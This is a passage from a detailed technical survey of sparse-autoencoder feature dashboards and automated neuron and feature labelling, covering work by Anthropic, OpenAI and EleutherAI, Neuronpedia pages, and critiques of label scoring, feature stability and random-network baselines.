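Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated extremely rarely and looked like artifacts of training. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its MLP layer provides. They warn that this figure probably overstates the method's success, because the baseline, a model with the MLP switched off entirely, is especially bad.

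### The panels of a dashboard

One of the 4,096 features activates mainly on Arabic script. The script is useful for checking a dashboard because a computer can recognise its characters without human judgement.

The most prominent panel shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, with each token shaded by how active the feature is there. For the Arabic feature, these texts make it obvious what activates it most. But the top twenty texts are a tiny, extreme sample, which can hide a polysemantic neuron's other meanings. The 2023 pages also show just four tokens on each side of the chosen token, so a reader can miss earlier text that caused the activation.

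The page divides the feature's activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and shows examples from each, so readers can check whether the meaning holds when the feature is less active. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens where the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25% of those where it is barely active. The weak examples may reflect a badly learned direction, interference from other features, or a slightly wrong label, and readers cannot tell which from the panel. The panel gives every interval the same amount of space, even if one contains a thousand times more tokens than another.

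A histogram shows how common each level of activation is. The accompanying density figure is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. Two humps can indicate that the feature has two meanings. The histogram leaves out tokens with zero activation, so it does not show cases the feature misses. For example, the Arabic feature does not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, because another feature covers them. The reader needs a separate collection of Arabic text to discover this.

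Another panel lists the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The tool calculates a feature's effect on these scores by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights between the feature's layer and the output, leaving out or approximating any rescaling. This panel comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on which texts someone chose. For the Arabic feature, the promoted tokens are mostly pieces of Arabic characters.

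The list can still exaggerate the feature's effect. A large weight has little effect if the activation is always small, or if other parts of the model have already made the word very unlikely. In a deeper model, the direct calculation also leaves out the feature's effects through later layers. Bricken and colleagues compared two separately trained models that each had a feature for abbreviations of the journal PLOS ONE in citations. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both features strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and the rest of each list was mostly noise.

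For this reason the pages also show the effect of removing the feature as the model processes a text. The researchers subtract the feature's contribution, run the rest of the model, and underline each token in one colour if its prediction got worse and in another if it improved. Removing the Arabic feature made Arabic characters harder to predict and a full stop easier to predict. The underlines show that the feature mattered in those passages, which is stronger evidence than a list of promoted words but covers far fewer situations.

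The panel of related neurons helps readers check whether the autoencoder has just rediscovered a neuron. The neuron that correlates best with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction has sizeable contributions from 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. Somebody inspecting neurons one at a time would probably never have noticed that the model handles Arabic script separately. A random direction would also correlate weakly with every neuron, so a low correlation can rule out a copied neuron but can't show that a feature is meaningful.

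### Two pages about "clean"

Neuronpedia has pages in this format for dictionaries of different sizes that the researcher Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Two of the pages concern cleanliness, and both describe the residual stream at the start of layer 8.

| | Dictionary of 3,072 features | Dictionary of 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature number | 90 | 24,074 |
| Automatic label | "references to cleanliness and tidiness, especially in the context of physical spaces" | "terms related to the act of cleaning" |
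| Some promoted tokens | liness, ashore, robe, cleaner, slate, linen | liness, cleaner, ashore, linen, Clean, cleaners |
| Density | 0.875% | 0.026% |
| Largest coordinate of the direction | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The promoted tokens are continuations, not synonyms. "Liness" completes "cleanliness", "se" (on both lists) completes "cleanse", and "slate" follows "clean" in a common phrase. "Ashore" has no obvious connection and may be interference. The two pages share seven of their ten most promoted tokens and six of their ten most suppressed. These lists depend on the features' directions, so the two directions are probably similar.

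The densities are more informative than the labels. Both pages draw on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. At a density of 0.875%, the feature in the small dictionary would be active on around 27,500 of them, or one token in every 114. Ordinary web text mentions cleanliness far less often than that, so the feature must also activate, probably weakly, on a lot of other text, and its label at best describes its strong activations. In the large dictionary, the density is 0.026%, or about 820 tokens, which is much more plausible for a feature about cleaning.

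This looks like feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The sparsity penalty encourages splitting because a larger dictionary can give each context a direction that fits it better without activating more features at once, while a small one has to cover many contexts with one direction. Bricken and colleagues found a clear case with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one for base64. The one with 4,096 had three, which mostly activated on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode readable text. The one with 16,384 had many more.

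The researchers hadn't expected the distinction between encoded text and other data. The distinction between letters and digits came from how the model divides text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so the token after a single-digit token is unlikely to start with a digit. A separate feature for digits lets the model use that fact. These divisions don't always form a neat tree, because features can also merge or recombine as the dictionary grows.

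The two pages for "clean" are consistent with a split but don't establish one, because they show only one narrower feature in the larger dictionary and a split needs at least two. To check, one would see which features in the larger dictionary activate on the tokens that activate feature 90. Those features might concern tidiness, washing and "clean" in the sense of "completely". Or there may be only one feature for cleaning, with unrelated features activating on the remaining tokens.

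The labels don't settle the matter either, because different models wrote them. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the one for the small dictionary, and GPT-4o mini wrote the other. A Neuronpedia page for a cleanliness feature at layer 2 has labels from both models, one about "hygiene-related terms" and one about "cleanliness-related concepts", so part of the difference in wording between the layer 8 pages may come from the choice of model.

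### People's ratings of features and neurons

Adam Jermyn, a researcher on the 2023 study, rated features and neurons without being told which was which, to see whether features are easier to understand. For each one, he formed an interpretation from the texts and promoted tokens, then scored his confidence in it, how well the texts and tokens fitted it, and how specific it was, for a maximum of 14 points. He rated examples from across the range of activations, so a neuron couldn't score well just because its top texts looked consistent.

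He scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The difference is very large, but it depends on one rater with a stake in the project, who may sometimes have guessed which items were features because features are inactive on far more tokens. The neurons also came from a tiny model that may have had to pack its features together unusually tightly. Arora and colleagues later found that neurons in much larger models are about as sparse as sparse-autoencoder features, which is a reason not to assume that the gap in scores would be this wide elsewhere.

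### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear in 2023 whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They changed the sparsity penalty slightly, multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's direction instead of fixing all lengths at 1. Either rule prevents an autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate.

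They trained three dictionaries.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that never activated | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary is eight times the size of the middle one but has only a little over four times as many working features. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some "dead" features may respond to things too rare to appear in that sample. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the residual stream activations, which leaves up to 35% that the feature pages don't show.

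Many features were abstract. For example, one activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. Its top texts alone might have suggested a feature for typing errors, so the researchers tested it on new inputs. The feature also activated on the same mistake in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum activation on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the faulty program, the model predicted the output of a correct one. Readers can form a hypothesis from a dashboard, but they need experiments like these to narrow it down.

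The study's more systematic tests measured specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, scored about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, from 0 if the label was irrelevant to the passage to 3 if it fitted the active text cleanly. Strong activations almost always fitted their labels, and weak ones fitted less well. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret. They also compared random features with random neurons and found the features more specific on average.

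Conversely, a feature is sensitive if it activates whenever its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure and left it for later work. They did test their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was the most active feature in every example. This is encouraging for that feature, but it doesn't show how often a typical feature misses its concept.

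Many concepts had no feature. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that concepts whose names appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own feature. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, a concept that occurs about once in every 12 million tokens has a roughly even chance of having its own. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need around a billion working features for the same chance.

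A model may have a concept even if no single feature represents it. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, could together identify New York City. Somebody who searches the dashboards for a dangerous capability and finds nothing therefore can't conclude much, especially if the capability is rare in ordinary text. There are also too many dashboards to read. At one minute each, 12 million would take nearly 23 years to read nonstop, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not solved the problem of exploring them.

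Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones had covered with one feature. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A user who looks at a single feature's page from the largest dictionary would see only part of how the model represents the city.

### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

The best-known result came from steering. The researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had observed, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a version that the public could talk to for 24 hours. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

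This is good evidence that, inside the model, the direction has something to do with the bridge. The researchers labeled the feature by looking only at what activated it. They then changed it in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, and the replies matched the label. However, raising the feature to ten times its maximum doesn't show what it contributes at ordinary strength, or whether the model could discuss the bridge without it.

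Removing features at their ordinary strength answers that better. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Sonnet could continue with words such as "sad" or "happy". The two features that most favoured "sad" represented sadness and a desire to be alone. Apart from features that respond to the start of any text, the three most active were the one for a desire to be alone, one for the word "be" in "want to be", and one for the word "alone". A dashboard that ranks features only by activation would have left out the sadness feature, which affected the answer, and shown two that mostly described the wording.

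### Top examples can suggest a false meaning

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how easily top examples can mislead. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels involved someone taking an object out of a coat or briefcase.

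Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of random sets. Neurons had an average of about 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Most worryingly, both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated random directions, which no one would expect to have a meaning.

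This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each dataset also covers its own region of the space, so the farthest cluster differs from one dataset to the next. A consistent set of top texts therefore shows that the model groups similar sentences together, but doesn't necessarily show anything about the direction.

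The 2023 dashboards address part of this problem. They show weaker activations as well as the strongest, and the removal tests and promoted tokens depend on what the model does with the feature. Sparse-autoencoder features are also not arbitrary directions, so the BERT result doesn't apply to them directly. But Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, which a standard dashboard does not do. The text on the "clean" pages, for example, all comes from a single collection of web pages.

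### Dictionaries from untrained networks

If a method for finding learned concepts gives equally good results on a network that has learned nothing, those results need another explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) describes a test of this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

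For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, particularly in larger models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The label scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

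The control suggests that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for the word "file", for example. That feature has an accurate label and gets a high score, even though training did not produce it. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features from random networks remained tied to one or a few.

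Bricken and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2023, when they shuffled their small model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Heap and colleagues cite that work as showing that automatic scores can distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, but the results in its appendix are mixed. When a language model predicted activations from the labels, the median score was higher for the shuffled model, because many of its features responded to exactly one word. The shuffled model did worse in the human ratings. It also did worse when the language model had to guess from a label which tokens the feature promotes, scoring 50%, no better than chance, against a median of 74% for the trained model.

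The objection is serious for average scores but less so for a careful reading of a whole page. A random network is unlikely to produce a feature whose label fits both the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. An average label score for a dictionary shows that the labels are accurate, but a developer who publishes only that score should also report the same measure for a randomised model.

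### Different training runs find different features

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared runs on an MLP in Meta's open model Llama 3 8B. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

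The figure depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Many recent ones use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the others to zero. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than those with the older sparsity penalty that Anthropic had used. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when k was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

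Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions depend mostly on the stable features. The unstable ones contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Together, they also occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Two runs might describe the same plane with different pairs of arrows. Both pairs would capture what lies in the plane, even though no arrow in one matched an arrow in the other.

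This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a dashboard shows individual arrows. A reader can't tell from a page's panels whether the feature would reappear in another run. Adding that information should take little extra computation. *Neighbor Crowding* describes a classifier that predicts a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable feature and one unstable one, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time.

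### Reading features from the weights

Most of these objections concern evidence that researchers gather by running texts through a model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose describing features from the weights alone. To find which tokens tend to switch a feature on, they multiply its encoder weights by the model's vector for each input token. They also multiply its decoder direction by the model's output weights, the same calculation used for the panel of promoted words. The method needs no language model to write labels and no text collection, so the choice of dataset can't distort its results.

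They then test whether a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group. The tokens must be spelled alike and have similar vectors inside the model, and the feature's effect must fall mainly on a few tokens. On average across layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed the test for output tokens. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, although the pattern across layers changed little when they adjusted the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly passed the test for input tokens, while those in late layers mostly passed the test for output tokens. A page that lists only promoted words would therefore make many early features look meaningless.

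Liu and Deng checked the output side by removing features in real texts. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. This confirms that the calculation from the weights predicts a real effect, but the test was fairly easy to pass because they had selected the passing features for their strong effect on particular tokens.

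The features that failed, roughly three quarters of those in the Gemma models, may still be meaningful. A feature for "freeze", "frozen" and "freezer" can meet the requirement for similar spelling, but a feature for errors in code might well fail because it has no such family of words. Some features may matter mainly because they change the next layer's attention pattern, an effect Liu and Deng also calculate from the weights. They found these effects strongest in the middle layers, where the fewest Gemma features promote a recognisable group of words. A dashboard's list of promoted words is likely to look like noise for such a feature, even when the feature affects the answer.

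## OpenAI's neuron viewer and labels written by language models

The automatic labels on feature dashboards go back to a project that OpenAI published in May 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short label for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They also built a neuron viewer, a public website that showed each neuron's label, the label's score and texts that activated the neuron. The method is still in use. Neuronpedia's page *oai_token-act-pair* describes a version adapted to newer models and lists labels by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

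### Writing a label and scoring it

The researchers first ran a large collection of texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded how active each neuron was on each token. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university seminar notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the collection had 50,000 texts, and for each neuron OpenAI used the 20 that activated it most. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the remaining three steps.

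1. GPT-4 reads some of the texts, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a label.
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives the label and some texts without activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the label's score.

If a_i is the real activation on token i, s_i is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

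r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(s_i − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The invented example below has three possible labels for one neuron and a text of five tokens.

| | Meet | me | on | Monday | morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
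| Prediction from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Prediction from "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Prediction from "times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

For "days of the week", the top of the fraction is 60 and the bottom is √(48 × 80), or about 62, so the score is 0.97. "Words about time" is too broad and leads to a prediction of 10 on a token where the neuron is barely active. It still scores 0.79 because the predictions for "Monday" and the three inactive tokens are right.

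*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the project, reports that more than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had a label that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI considered most of these neurons not very interesting. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than ones people wrote. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

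OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI computed each score from ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The neuron is probably inactive on most of a random text, so the score mainly measures whether someone with the label could find the strongest activations. It is weak evidence of how well the label describes the neuron on the much larger number of tokens where it is moderately active.

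A low score is hard to interpret too. The neuron may have several unrelated meanings, or one that people have no words for, or GPT-4 may have written a bad label. Goodfire re-examined GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2026 and interpreted them differently.

OpenAI later found that it had run the models with a slightly different version of GPT-2's nonlinear function, according to a copy of its release notes on Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue. In GPT-2 Small, this bug changed the typical activation by only 0.009, so it probably affected few labels.

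### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a pipeline for sparse-autoencoder features that gives the scoring model simpler tasks.

In detection scoring, the model gets a label and five short texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI drew five activating texts from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones, and added 20 random texts that didn't activate it. Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. Every text activates the feature, but 50 have the active tokens marked and 20 have inactive tokens marked, and the model predicts which texts are marked correctly.

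A model that answered "yes" every time would be right on 50 of the 70 texts, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on the "yes" cases with the rate on the "no" cases. Always answering "yes" then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with OpenAI's, so the measures are related but not interchangeable. More seriously, when the researchers looked at individual features, they found that the scoring model used in fuzzing was very bad at recognising incorrect markings, even though the pipeline had chosen the marked tokens at random.

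Generation scoring reverses the task. A model writes ten texts that should activate the feature according to its label, and the score is the number that do. In a test of 300 labels, a significant fraction led the model to write texts that did not activate the feature. EleutherAI couldn't tell how much of this was due to bad labels and how much to the model that wrote the texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) also studies whether features activate on new texts that resemble their examples, the question Templeton and colleagues had left for later.

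### The cost of a label

EleutherAI estimated what it would cost to label and score 1.5 million GPT-2 features at 2024 prices.

| Method | Total | Per feature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |
| EleutherAI's pipeline with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| Earlier methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |

The two lower totals appear to include very little scoring. EleutherAI's price list gives $3,400 per million features for labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $2,540 for scoring by detection or fuzzing, or about $8,900 in total for 1.5 million features. But the scoring price covers one prompt with five texts. A full detection test of 70 texts would need 14 prompts, raising the scoring cost to around $36,000 per million features.

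Prices for language models have changed since 2024, so the token counts are more useful for a current estimate. A label took about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens, and one scoring prompt took about 778 and 12. If a model costs p dollars per million input tokens and q dollars per million output tokens, then a million features cost roughly

1,741p + 42q dollars.

At $1 for input and $5 for output, for example, that would cost about $1,950, or 0.2 cents per feature. Doing the same for the 47.3 million neurons of Kimi K2 would cost around $92,000 at the same prices, which a large company could easily afford. These figures leave out the cost of running Kimi K2 itself on enough text to find examples for every neuron.

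*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to label features without collecting examples. The method inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to write the label. The trained model can label features it has not seen, including ones from separately trained dictionaries. With a small added component, it also works on features from other language models.

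Checking labels by hand is far more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision conference paper, budgets about $2.20 to test one label for one neuron with three raters and 180 inputs, with an expected error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlations. At that rate, testing 1.5 million labels would cost $3.3 million.

### Labels that are too broad or fit only the strongest activations

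In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested OpenAI's best labels. They counted about 1,700 neurons, or about one in 180, whose labels scored at least 0.8, and picked 300 at random. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fitted the label.

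On average, 64% of the words that fitted a label activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the tokens that activated it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about a class on Wednesdays, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels assigned to random neurons did far worse, so OpenAI's labels did contain information. But within this group of 300, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

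The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, so a weak response to "Philadelphia" counted against the label as much as a strong one. OpenAI, however, had only claimed to explain the strongest activations. Even so, a dashboard user who reads the label "days of the week" will probably expect the neuron to respond to "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". All five top texts contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, even though it is wrong about "2001".

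Detection scoring has the same weakness, because its 20 inactive texts are also random. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but few random texts contain "stop", so the mistake rarely lowers the score. A label that mentions only "don't" is too narrow, which is easier to detect because some activating texts contain "won't".

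A better test would use texts that nearly match the label but don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for such texts by similarity. For the "stop" feature, a good one would be "they stop at every station". They report that these comparisons reveal biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They also developed a labeller that writes a label in separate components and repeatedly revises it by exploring a tree of alternatives, and found that both changes improved the labels. OpenAI's 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were too broad and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron.

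Labels can also be wrong because the labelling model saw only the strongest activations. EleutherAI compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from examples sampled across the whole activation range. The labels from the top examples were narrower and scored worse on GPT-2 features, particularly where the feature was less active. Giving the labelling model more information, such as the tokens a feature promotes, or letting it reason step by step didn't help much and often made the labels vaguer.

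Errors of this kind matter most when the label names something abstract. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that other methods would identify as representing reasoning. They tested whether inserting tokens into texts was enough to activate the features, and had a language model look for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can respond to simple cues that tend to accompany reasoning. Steering the features barely changed the model's results on the study's benchmarks.

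### Labels that leave out a feature's effects

OpenAI's labels describe only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops, for instance, might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate and receive the same score in both cases.

To test whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's answers, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one run into another. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If some neurons represent the year, copying their activations from the first run into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles or naming a country's capital.

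On most tasks, the neurons with the highest-scoring labels for a concept did no better than random neurons, though neurons labelled as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Neurons that the researchers chose by measuring activity on the relevant words did much better than both the label-chosen and the random neurons, so the model had neurons that mattered but that the labels failed to identify. Replacing a single neuron did not change the answer in the expected way on any task, which suggests that the neuron was also too small a unit for these tasks.

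A correct label can also get a bad score. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. A model that saw only these examples found no pattern. The tokens the feature promotes include "her", "she" and "herself", so a good description would be "promotes female pronouns". A scoring model couldn't use that description to predict which texts activate the feature unless it could also predict when Pythia was about to write one of these pronouns.

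### Vague labels and shared labels

More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, pizza toppings or both. A scoring model may interpret the label differently from a person reading the dashboard. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free-form sentences with a small formal language that combines patterns of wording and meaning. The resulting labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

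One label can also fit many features. McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. If forty features are labelled "legal terms", each label may be accurate, but a user searching the dashboard by label still doesn't know which feature to open.

Researchers often judge a whole dictionary by its average label score, but a low average could come from poor features or poor labels. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) criticise the usual procedure for not separating the two and look for measures that don't need labels. High averages can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a score of 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders and 0.87 for versions partly restricted to random values. This fits what Heap and colleagues found with untrained networks.

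### Diagnosing failures with DECODE

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an interface that helps experts decide whether the label or the feature is at fault. They tried it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 20 example texts from across its activation range. Each label has a detection score, a fuzzing score and a score for how closely its meaning matches the activating texts.

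DECODE also measures how much the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each label has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases. A group's weight counts in full if all three labels contribute to it, by half if two do, and not at all if only one does. The agreement score is the sum of these counted weights, divided by three. If two labels consist of the phrase "missing items" and the third is "legal citations", the score is (½ × 2 + 0) / 3, or 0.33. Agreement is only a rough guide to accuracy, because three language models can easily make the same mistake.

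The expert then works through three stages.

1. The interface shows pairs of features with similar directions, side by side. The expert looks for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily, which Kim and colleagues call incoherent splitting. One feature, for example, was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine until the expert compared the two.
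2. For each remaining feature, the expert looks for a pattern in the example texts, compares it with the labels and scores, and decides whether the feature is well explained.
3. If it isn't, the expert chooses a reason. The labels may have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, or a pattern in the context, such as a topic. Or the feature may have no clear pattern, which counts as noisy activation.

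Nobody can do this for 16,384 features, so at each stage a small classifier is trained on the expert's decisions and makes the decisions for the rest. The expert first judges typical cases, then cases where the classifier's prediction is uncertain, and finally cases where the predictions of two other classifiers differ from its own.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on the task and made between 138 and 168 decisions by hand. After the classifier had labelled the remaining features, between 45% and 51% were marked as well explained in each session. Noisy activation was by far the most common failure, affecting more than 7,000 features in every session. If that is right, better labelling prompts would fix only a minority of the failures, and the autoencoder needs improvement.

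To check these results, a language model and one of DECODE's developers independently sorted the 233 features that at least one expert had manually placed in a final category. The developer then read the model's reasons and chose a final category for each feature. Kim and colleagues compared each method with these categories using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

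| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert with the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

One expert was barely better than the automatic scores overall, but the two methods led to different mistakes. The automatic method identified only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, but also rejected more of the good ones. In a safety audit that relies on the labels, accepting a meaningless feature is probably worse than rejecting a good one.

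The experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while those the classifier made for them scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The figure for three experts combined is inflated because the reference contains only features that at least one of them had examined by hand. It doesn't show how accurate the categories are for the other 16,151 features. However, the reference over-represents difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones.

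The experts made little use of the label scores. One read the labels' shared phrases before the example texts and later reversed three decisions; the other two, who started with the texts, did not. Kim and colleagues recommend that interfaces show the texts first. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether the feature responded, which DECODE doesn't allow.

DECODE also relies on example texts to judge whether a feature is meaningful. Kim and colleagues accept that features best understood through their outputs may need a separate category. An expert who saw only the function words and punctuation that activate EleutherAI's pronoun feature would probably mark it as noisy and blame the autoencoder.

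## Neuronpedia and the production of dashboards at scale

Unlike DECODE, Neuronpedia lets visitors test a feature on their own text, because it keeps many of its models running as well as storing pages about them. This takes a lot of engineering, and some of the choices involved limit what a reader can learn from a page.

### From a labelling game to a research platform

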